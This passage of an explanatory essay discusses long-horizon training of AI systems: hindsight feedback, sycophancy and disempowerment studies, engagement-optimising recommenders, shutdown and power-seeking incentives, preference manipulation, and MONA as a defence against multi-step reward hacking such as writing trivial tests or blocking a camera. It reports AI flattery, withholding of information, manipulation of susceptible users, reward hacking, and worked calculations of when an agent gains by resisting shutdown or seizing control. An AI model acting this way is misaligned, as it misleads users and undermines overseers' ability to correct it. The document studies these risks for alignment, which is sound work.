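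Their answer covers manipulation but not the exploitation of errors already in the world model. Suppose a world model always wrongly predicts that cheap televisions last ten years. A chatbot can't influence this prediction, but it can learn that recommending cheap televisions earns good ratings. The Atari agents similarly exploited errors in frozen reward models.

The simulation also has to show the consequences that matter. In one failed case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model cost $950 and another $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot presented the $950 one as the only choice. The racks did adjust, so the simulated outcome looked fine, and the evaluator never learned about the cheaper machine. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, a small loss on this measure. But as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, partial hindsight still gave the chatbot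 an incentive to withhold information. Showing the evaluator all the information removes that incentive in the shopping task, but real life seldom offers such a complete list of what the person might have done instead.

Length is a further limit. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of true consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

```
γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)
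```

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. At γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after fifty steps. An evaluator therefore needs to see several times as many steps as the effective horizon. For a television, one step was enough, but advice about a marriage or a career might need years of simulated events, over which the world model's errors would accumulate. Liang and colleagues say that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for processes with many stages.

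To test whether the simulated customer behaves like real ones, thirty people judged each of ten scenarios. The language model's preferred store matched the majority's choice every time, and its purchases matched people's with 95% accuracy. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but imprecise, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about once in twenty attempts. The scenarios also came from the shopping task, where most people want the same thing once they know the requirement, so a majority vote is much more informative there than it would be about what people want from a friendship.

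The effects of training carried over to other tasks to some extent. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognize invented answers, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 on question answering. Training on immediate feedback about shopping lowered the score to 0.50, while hindsight training raised it to 0.58. The harm from immediate feedback therefore spread beyond shopping, which matters more here than the small gain from hindsight.

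### Flattering advice

A chatbot that gives personal advice can mislead people about themselves, just as the chatbot in the shopping task misled them about products. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people.

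Researchers tested 11 models on 11,587 descriptions of things people had done or were considering. On average, the models endorsed the user's action 49% more often than people did. The descriptions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame for a conflict. Voters had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

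Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the remaining one, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a disapproving one, on seven-point scales:

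| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the reply | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

"Repair" covers apologizing, trying to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. A developer who trained a model on the quality ratings would teach it to flatter.

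Participants trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI-written, but it changed their judgment just as much. Those who considered the adviser objective were influenced more, and participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Such an assessment is a forecast made under the system's influence, much like the customer's belief about the television, except that participants had no specification sheet to correct it.

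The experiments measured intentions immediately after a single conversation, so they don't show how the conflicts turned out. They also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval instead, so the difference could come from either. In the live chat, the most realistic experiment, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologize, so the lower willingness to repair is less clearly a harm there than in the other two experiments, where the forum had given a verdict. People gave higher ratings to the adviser that agreed with them, and that finding doesn't depend on any verdict.

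### Approval in real use

Laboratory studies can't show how often such conversations happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their value judgments with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

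In the sample, 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100, had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. A typical example is a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

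The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. One typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition".

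These rates could be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues regard them as a lower bound, because people who regret something don't usually come back to tell the chatbot. But a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from false positives alone. The grader came within one severity level of human judges in over 95% of test cases, which is good agreement but not precise enough to rule out an error rate that small.

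Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes preferred the more disempowering response.

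People who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and a high rating doesn't prove that the user misjudged it. Sharma and colleagues mention the possibility that people really do want to defer. Still, their data point to a problem for RLHS. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them, so a second rating a month later would have been another thumbs-up. Hindsight helps only if the evaluator can recognize a bad outcome, and a customer who can read "4K" on the box is much better able to do that than someone who takes every coincidence as proof of a plot.

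None of this shows whether ordinary users are better off for taking a chatbot's advice. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, whose full title adds that the advice leaves their well-being no higher. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites the study on social advice. If the finding holds up, developers can't treat following the advice as a sign of benefit either. But a lack of improvement is a milder result than the harm in the shopping experiment, and some people may have wanted reassurance or a second opinion rather than greater well-being.

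### From clicks to retention

Developers of recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a user sees, faced the same problem earlier. The first systems optimised for clicks, views and likes. Researchers and platforms later found that these measures often did not match what users wanted in the longer term, and switched to optimising for what they called long-term value. In practice, as Denton and colleagues recount, this mostly meant retention, or whether users kept coming back.

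An invented example shows what the change does and doesn't fix. Three feeds differ in how many clicks they get per visit, how likely the user is to return the next day, and how much each visit benefits the user. A user who returns with probability p makes 1/(1 − p) visits on average:

| Feed | Clicks per visit | Chance of return | Visits | Total clicks | Benefit per visit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
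| sensational | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| informative | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| habit-forming | 6 | 0.95 | 20 | 120 | −0.5 | −10 |

A platform that maximizes clicks per visit chooses a sensational feed, which drives people away over time. If it maximizes total clicks or visits over a longer period, it chooses a habit-forming feed, which is the worst for the user. The longer horizon corrects the mistake of driving people away, but the platform is still maximizing clicks or visits rather than benefit to the user. When the reward is wrong, a farsighted system can do more harm than a short-sighted one.

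Retention is some evidence of benefit, because people tend to leave services that waste their time. In the example, the informative feed has both higher retention and greater benefit than the sensational one. The measure fails when people return for other reasons, such as habit or loneliness. Denton and colleagues write that optimising for retention often leaves addiction, echo chambers and weaker human relationships unaddressed, or makes them worse.

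Some platforms have tried asking users about their well-being, and researchers have proposed nudges such as suggesting a break. Denton and colleagues cite a paper on breaks by Eden Saig and Nir Rosenfeld, but its subtitle is *Sustainable optimization of long-term user engagement*, so the aim is still to keep people engaged for longer. In a 2024 review, Jonathan Stray and colleagues concluded that most recommender systems remain "myopic".

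The same thing could easily happen with chatbots. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so a company that replaced ratings with retention would get much the same behaviour.

### The case for a longer horizon

Denton and colleagues call the present approach "alignment myopia", by which they mean that it focuses too narrowly on what users prefer in the moment and too little on what happens later. They argue that developers should include long-term well-being in their training objectives. Their paper is a perspective that collects other people's findings and reports no new experiments.

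"Myopia" in this sense differs from myopic optimisation, since well-informed raters can make up for a short training horizon. Developers can therefore address it either by keeping the short horizon and giving raters better information, as in RLHS, or by training the system on what happens over weeks or months. The longer horizon creates a risk that the system will gain reward by changing what people want.

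Much of the argument is about effects that build up over many conversations, which no rating of a single conversation could capture even if every forecast in it were honest. Denton and colleagues divide them into four areas:

| Area | Benefit now | Possible cost later |
|---|---|---|
| thinking | faster work, less effort | weaker skills and recall |
| relationships | company, practice for difficult talks | less patience with other people |
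| feelings | comfort at any hour | dependence, less resilience |
| identity | a place to explore without judgment | less trust in one's own judgment |

One study followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early productivity gains from an AI tool came with a gradual loss of expertise. The loss matters all the more because specialists need that expertise to catch the AI's mistakes. A doctor who rated each use of the tool might reasonably have approved of every one. The loss from a single use is tiny and depends on how often the doctor uses the tool in future, which a rating of one answer doesn't cover.

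The evidence is mixed. Denton and colleagues also cite studies in which carefully designed AI tutors improved learning and AI companions reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had some friends. They want developers to preserve short-term usefulness while using methods that identify when present and future benefits conflict. They describe alignment as a problem with several objectives over time.

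### Who decides what is good for the user

Such objectives may be paternalistic. If a user asks for an essay and the assistant insists on teaching them to write it, the company has put its own view of what is good for the user above the user's request. Denton and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. Sharma and colleagues go further and regard it as a possible form of disempowerment, the harm they are trying to measure. They think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own value judgments, "however well-intentioned", may disempower them.

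The objection is weak when the user is wrong about a fact. The customer wanted 8K resolution, and a chatbot that tells the truth about the listing serves that goal. Hindsight feedback here relies on the customer's own goal and later judgment, so nobody else has to decide what is good for them.

The case for following a user's present preference is stronger when the user understands the consequences and still prefers the short-term benefit. Someone with a deadline may want an AI to write their essay even though they know they will learn nothing from it. Appealing to what they will think later doesn't fully settle the matter, because people's preferences can be inconsistent over time. They may come to regret the request, but their later judgment isn't automatically right. A user may also come to approve of something because the system has changed their standards.

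Defenders of longer horizons can reply that immediate ratings aren't neutral either, since a developer who trains only on them has decided to ignore what the user will think a month later. This is a fair point, but it supports consulting the user about both the present and the future rather than letting the company decide for them. The simplest way to do this is for the assistant to ask whether the user wants to learn or just needs the essay finished, and to let users set a standing preference when they aren't under pressure.

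Sharma and colleagues judge an AI by how it helps. In the best case on their scale, it helps users clarify their values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment, so it doesn't choose an outcome for anyone. But in the conversations they flagged for distorted value judgments, nearly all users had explicitly asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?". An assistant that always hands the question back overrides that request, so even a policy designed to protect autonomy is somewhat paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by treating deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values.

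### Whose standard of well-being

Even if everyone agreed to count the future, they would still have to agree on what to count. Suppose a quick answer to a student is worth 5 in satisfaction and nothing in learning, while a guided exercise is worth 3 in satisfaction and 4 in learning. If learning has weight w, the exercise is better when

```
3 + 4w > 5,   that is, when   w > 0.5
```

No experiment can determine the weight w. A literature student and an engineer who needs one cover letter might reasonably choose different values, and a company that sets a single w for millions of users makes that choice for all of them.

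Denton and colleagues accept that standards of well-being are plural and depend on culture. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, according to which values, and who gains or loses. Stating these choices lets people see them and object, even if it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Such choices also affect how to interpret the evidence. For example, Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as good, and note that their participants and their Reddit verdicts probably reflect American norms.

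People with very different ideas of a good life can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't lie about a television or confirm a delusion. Developers could therefore set minimum standards for such cases and leave the rest to the user's own preferences. This resembles setting a minimum return for each of several rewards. As with other limits on averages, a chatbot that is honest enough on average may still deceive a few people badly, so the standard would have to apply to each conversation.

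### The trouble with measuring later benefit

Long-term effects take time to appear, and by then many other things have happened to the person. Denton and colleagues point out that diary studies and panels, which follow the same people over time, are hard to run on a large scale. They add that the results usually arrive after developers have built the model and rarely affect its training.

Small effects make the difficulty worse because detecting them takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 63 people in each group. For a difference one tenth as large, they need about 6,300 in each. An immediate reaction to flattery may be large enough to detect in a modest experiment, but the effect of a chatbot's tone on someone's well-being a year later is probably much smaller.

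Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot for several months would deal with the confounding, because the groups would otherwise differ only by chance. It would show which version left people better off, but not which responses were responsible. If a user has 300 conversations in half a year and then fills in one questionnaire, all 300 conversations share a single score. GRPO has the same problem with the tokens of an answer, but it can sample more answers to the same prompt in seconds, whereas a user's half-year can't be repeated.

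Developers can look for an early sign that predicts the later benefit and train on that. This sign is another proxy, and the history of retention suggests that it may stop predicting benefit once a system optimises for it. Developers can also simulate the consequences, which is faster than waiting for real ones and allows many repetitions. The results are only as accurate as the world model, so somebody has to check it against what happens to real people.

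Developers could avoid some of these problems by leaving the slow, long-term measure out of the reward and using it only to check the fast one, much as Knox recommends plotting the true return next to the shaped return during training. Such a check can reveal a divergence like the one in Liang and colleagues' shopping results, where satisfaction and utility moved in opposite directions. A check needs far less data than a training signal because it compares only a few versions of a system instead of millions of responses. The company will often have replaced the model by the time the results arrive, so findings about a type of behaviour, such as the effect of flattery on people's willingness to apologize, are more likely to remain useful than a score for one version.

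## What a longer horizon gives an agent reason to do

A developer who wants an assistant to serve people over months could train it on outcomes over that period, with a discount factor γ close to 1. The assistant would then earn reward for slow benefits, such as a skill the user gradually learns. It would also earn reward for anything else that raises later rewards, including keeping people from switching it off.

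### The worth of staying in operation

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in which it is running. After every step there is a 1% chance that people switch it off for good, and from then on it gets nothing. The chance of survival shrinks the weight of later rewards just as γ does:

```
utility with the risk         = 1 + 0.99γ + (0.99γ)² + …   = 1/(1 − 0.99γ)
utility without the risk      = 1 + γ + γ² + …             = 1/(1 − γ)
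gain from removing the risk   = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − 0.99γ)
```

| Discount factor | Utility with the risk | Utility without it | Gain | Chance of success that justifies an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 909 | 9% |

At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is ten steps, and the agent has a 90% chance of surviving that long. At γ = 0.999 the horizon is 1,000 steps, but the agent can expect to run for only about 100, so the risk of stopping early reduces its possible utility by roughly nine tenths.

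The last column covers attempts that might fail, assuming that people switch the agent off immediately after a failure. An agent with γ = 0.9 gains only from an attempt that is nearly certain to work. With γ = 0.999, it gains on average even from an attempt with a 90% chance of failing.

The calculation assumes that the reward is positive and stops at shutdown. With a reward of −1 per step, the signs reverse and the agent gains from shutdown. It also assumes that the risk stays at 1% whatever the agent does. If cooperating brought the risk down to 0.1%, removing the remaining risk would be worth only 9 at γ = 0.99. A deadline also limits the gain. In a 50-step task without discounting, removing the 1% risk is worth 10.5. The reward function does not depend on whether people wanted the agent to stop.

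*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses almost the same model, but the agent gives up one step's reward to take control away from people and may incur a further penalty. The gain is therefore 1 lower than in the table, before subtracting any further penalty. With a 1% risk and no further penalty, the agent gains by taking control when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

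Saklakov represents a well-designed agent as having a very large penalty for taking control. The penalty needed depends on γ. A penalty of 100 is enough at γ = 0.99, where the gain from taking control is 48.7, but not at γ = 0.999, where the gain is 908. An engineer who raised γ without revising the penalty could remove the protection by accident.

Saklakov also argues that no stable peace is possible if the agent loses nothing by taking control, because people who foresee this will shut it down first. This conclusion depends on assuming that an attempt always succeeds and that both sides know each other's incentives. The model shows how the agent's incentive to take control grows with γ, but not how likely a real system is to act on that incentive.

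### How many goals favour staying on

The agent above was rewarded for running, so the result is unsurprising. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what happens across many reward functions.

A small example shows the idea. From the start, an agent can switch itself off and stay off forever, or enter a hallway that leads to k rooms. It picks one room and stays there forever. The off state, the hallway and each room all get a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Multiplying the utilities by 1 − γ makes them easier to compare:

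```
switching off    = reward of the off state
staying on       = (1 − γ) × reward of the hallway + γ × reward of the best room
```

The best of k random rooms has an average reward of k/(k + 1). The chance that staying on is the better choice works out as (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1):

| Rooms | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 66.5% | 67% |
| 9 | 50% | 86% | 89.6% | 90% |
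| 99 | 50% | 94% | 98.5% | 99% |

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the off state with the hallway, so the number of rooms makes no difference. As γ approaches 1, the hallway stops mattering and the agent chooses among all the places where it could end up, only one of which is the off state.

The theorems rely on symmetry, so they don't require rewards to be random in this particular way. If the off state is best under some reward function, exchanging its reward with that of one room gives a new function under which staying on is best when γ is close to 1. With two rooms there are two such exchanges, so for every reward function that favours switching off, there are two that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for any MDP in which one branch contains a copy of the other branch's long-run possibilities, plus additional ones. A version that holds for every γ also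 requires the larger branch to reproduce what happens in the smaller one step by step.

They also define the power of a state as the average utility available from it:

```
POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [ U(s) − r(s) ]
```

The formula excludes the state's own reward, and the factor in front keeps power from growing with γ. In the example, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of k/(k + 1). An agent that enters the hallway is therefore "seeking power" in this technical sense, even if it only wants to sit in one particular room.

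The main objection is that nobody chooses reward functions at random. A designer can give the off state a high reward, and training may favour some goals over others, so the theorems' count of reward functions that favour staying on isn't the probability that a trained system will have one. But the theorems do imply that a designer can't expect an agent to accept shutdown merely because its reward function has no term for it.

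The count also depends on how the modeller defines the states. Suppose the agent can leave any of nine messages before it switches off, and the model treats these as nine off states with their own rewards. The nine rooms then no longer outnumber the off states. The theorems also concern optimal policies, whereas training usually produces suboptimal ones. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly addressed this in 2022 by extending the argument to other decision rules whose choices change when someone changes their targets.

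Saklakov cites the 2021 result as showing that "almost all" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, a stronger claim than the symmetry argument supports. With two rooms, a third of the reward functions still favour switching off, however high γ is.

### Changing what people want

An agent that learns from people's reactions can also raise its later rewards by changing the people. Suppose a video service earns 1 per day by showing a user the documentaries they like. It could show outrage clips instead, which earn nothing for five days while the user's taste changes, and 2 per day after that:

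```
documentaries    = 1/(1 − γ)
outrage clips    = 2γ⁵/(1 − γ)
```

| Discount factor | Documentaries | Outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 190 |

When γ is above about 0.87, the agent earns more reward by changing the user's taste than by serving it. As with shutdown, the agent gives up a little reward now to get more later, and a longer horizon makes more such trades worthwhile.

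Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They put the person's current preferences into the state of the MDP, so that an action can change the reward function. The designer then has to decide which preferences count. If each day's video is scored by the user's taste on that day, the outrage clips have the higher return at a high γ. If every video is scored by the user's original taste, the clips are worth nothing, and the service has no reason to change the user's taste. But the same rule would count against a piano teacher whose pupil comes to enjoy difficult music.

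Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of the best policy. Each one either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too restrictive to allow useful change. A shorter horizon only partly helps. A service that looks no more than five days ahead has no reason to spend time developing a new taste in the user, but if outrage clips already earned 1.1 on the first day, it would show them anyway and change the user's taste as a side effect.

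In a later study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the others. This is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to target the people whose approval is easiest to win. But the users were simulated, and the study doesn't show that a system would reshape someone's tastes over months.

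### Training on one step at a time

A developer could remove these investments by setting γ to 0, but that would also remove the useful ones. In the running example, an agent that looks only at the next state's reward goes left.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get some of the foresight back. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training adds this estimate to the immediate reward and ignores everything that happens afterwards:

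```
ordinary training maximizes:   r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …
MONA maximizes:                r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)
```

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. It specifically targets plans that need two or more steps to work, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught.

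If the overseer's forecasts are perfect, the one-step agent still chooses optimally. In the running example, the approval would be 4.5 for "left" and 8.1 for "right", and the agent goes right. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in general. When the approval equals the expected utility of what follows under the best policy, the reward plus the approval is the action value Q, so choosing the action with the highest total is optimal. If the approval instead describes how things would go under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because choosing the highest total is then a single improvement step of policy iteration.

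#### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it affects, and use it to work out which events an agent gains by influencing. An agent has an incentive to control an event if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that event, to a reward that training maximizes.

Under ordinary training, an action affects the immediate state, which affects the next state, and so on. The rewards from all these states count, so the agent has an incentive to control every one of them. Under MONA, an action is evaluated only by the immediate reward, which depends on the immediate state, and by the approval. The action still affects later states, but nothing that happens in them changes its evaluation.

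In the shutdown example, the gain from removing the risk at γ = 0 is 1 − 1 = 0, so an agent trained with MONA would have a reason to interfere with its off switch only if the overseer approved.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will behave well. A trained model may have habits or goals that this training never rewarded. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the overseer within a single step, for example by giving a misleading explanation of why its action is useful.

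### Why value does no harm here

Approval is an estimate of value placed inside a reward, the same mixture that did so much damage when an agent added up its rewards over time. The three-state example, in which an agent can stay in an unpleasant state just before the goal, shows the difference. A one-step agent in the unpleasant state makes this comparison:

| Action | Reward now | Value of the next state | Total |
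|---|---|---|---|
| stay | −1 | 97.06 | 96.06 |
| move to the goal | −1 | 99.03 | 98.03 |

The agent moves. If it stayed, it would score 96.06 again on the next step, but training never adds the two scores together, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

Raising γ while keeping the same approval scores would restore the loop. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that looks several steps ahead, but it adds up ordinary rewards over those steps and counts approval only once, at the end.

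The approval also has to be accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. An overseer who rated staying 2 points too high, an error of about 2%, would keep the agent in the unpleasant state forever. In this example, an error of nearly the same size in an ordinary reward did the same damage. MONA removes the harm that comes from adding up correct values, but a persistent mistake about which action is better can still do harm.

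### Writing tests for its own code

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve small programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. Then it wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of those tests the program passed. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but had no instructions to check whether the tests covered the problem. This score counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

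An invented case shows why the two steps together invite cheating:

| Tests | Test score × 0.1 | Program's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary training judges the test-writing step by the sum of the overseer's scores, so it favors trivial tests. MONA favors thorough tests because it judges that step by the test score alone, even though the overseer gives the same scores under both methods.

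The researchers built 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Because the model already solved such problems well and would have had little to learn, they told it that it was a bad programmer. They ran each method ten times.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods were producing better programs. By about 500 steps, the model with ordinary training had begun to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both input and output, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also avoided a 0.016-point penalty, because programs lost 0.002 points per character. Later the model wrote programs that returned a constant. The model trained with MONA sorted the list.

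Ordinary training ended with a higher score on the model's own tests, but the programs from MONA did better on separate, reliable tests. A developer who saw only the training score would have picked the wrong method.

It's less clear why MONA avoided trivial tests. If the grader had checked only correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones in the first step. In an interview by Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, said the grader probably had a slight preference for comprehensive tests and that this was probably the main reason. The team had not tried a grader without that preference. Lindner considers it realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. The experiment therefore supports MONA when the first step of a bad plan looks at least slightly worse to the overseer than an honest step, but it doesn't show what happens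 when the two look equally good.

### Pushing blocks past a camera

The other experiment takes place on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

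An honest plan that takes 8 steps earns 0.92, while a cheating plan that takes 20 steps earns 1.80, so an agent with a long enough horizon cheats. The MONA paper calculates approval from the utilities of a policy that does the task as intended.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original team released:

| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box | Fails |
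|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures come from neural networks trained with PPO. Farquhar and colleagues also used value iteration, where they could set the horizon exactly. Cheating became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. This safe range extended to longer horizons when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, a developer won't know how many steps the shortest harmful plan takes, so they would have to make a cautious guess when choosing the horizon.

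Another test started with an agent that always cheated. MONA trained this behaviour away in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This shows that the method does more than keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

However, a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that is better in the medium term turns out badly later. For similar reasons, a short-horizon agent can take the first step of a harmful plan by chance, if that step looks good by itself. They therefore prove only that a short horizon removes the incentive to set up such plans, not that it rules them out.

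### What the method leaves unsolved

#### Cheating within a single step

MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating in one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and printed the expected answer. The penalty for long programs limited this. MONA also doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering its user, because one flattering reply can win a high rating without any plan.

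Farquhar and colleagues answer that a single step is easier to check than a long plan, and that developers should make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate. This seems right for a short program, but it is less reassuring when one step, such as sending a message to a million people, can have a large effect.

#### Good plans that nobody foresees

An overseer can't approve of a plan whose benefits they don't see. The standard example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would hardly ever produce such a move.

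Filan doubts the example. Lee didn't dismiss the move when he saw it, and commentators seemed to half understand it. Some openings that Go programs invented may be better cases, because players couldn't see their point until they had followed them for about ten moves. But ten moves is a small part of a game of around 200, so an overseer who could look that far ahead might approve of them too.

The size of the loss is an empirical question. Filan suggests measuring it by training a Go program on one move at a time, with a strong amateur's judgments as the approval, and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects a good deal of improvement, because people can often recognize a good research proposal they couldn't have written. He doesn't claim the method would match training on outcomes when the reward is correct.

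Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought that monitoring could still catch most reward hacking and that the loss in performance wasn't yet worth accepting.

#### Approval that depends on outcomes

The obvious way to get better forecasts is to look at what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

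| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| the overseer imagines finishing the task personally | allows only plans the overseer could carry out |
| the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | misses plans the overseer can't understand |
| a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from cheating |
| the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | the agent can steer the overseer into completing a harmful plan |
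| the agent finishes the task in a simulator | much like ordinary training, within the simulator |
| the agent finishes the task for real | the same as ordinary training |

They tested something close to the fourth method in another environment. After the agent's first step, a frozen model finished the task, and its score became the approval for that step. Reward hacking over several steps returned, because the agent learned to leave hints that the frozen model acted on. The agent was trained on only one step, but the approval for that step now depended on the outcome of the whole task.

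This finding conflicts with the proposal to correct misleading ratings by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge a chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this use of hindsight addresses flattery, which takes a single step, but warn that it can reward harmful plans that take many steps. They would keep basing approval on foresight and use other oversight against flattery. Hindsight looks better for a chatbot that recommends one television, because the main danger is a false statement and the outcome is easy to check. The case for hindsight is weaker for an agent that acts for weeks and can influence how its results appear.

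### The debate over myopic training

Researchers had argued about myopic training on internet forums for years before MONA. Critics start from an equivalence. Any approval function can be turned into an ordinary reward function that has the same best policy:

```
reward(s, a) = approval(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next state)
```

This is the Bellman equation rearranged, with approval in place of Q. The critics ask why anyone should give up the chance to observe results if both kinds of training would lead to the same behaviour. An overseer who judges a business plan in advance has to predict a year of sales, while an ordinary reward can be given after the sales figures arrive.

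Defenders reply that the two methods differ once the overseer makes mistakes. A flawed reward function can give high reward to an extreme plan that its author never considered, and ordinary training searches for such plans. Under myopic training, the agent learns to follow such a plan only if the overseer rates each step above the alternatives, and a step towards disabling a camera will usually look strange. The equivalence doesn't refute this, because it shows how to convert a finished approval function into a reward function, not which of the two a person would specify correctly.

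Filan also put to Lindner an objection that Richard Ngo had raised in 2020. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the rest. If the finished book contains propaganda in favour of AI, the overseer may imagine the book selling well without seeing why, and approve the first paragraph. Short-sighted training then rewards a long manipulative plan.

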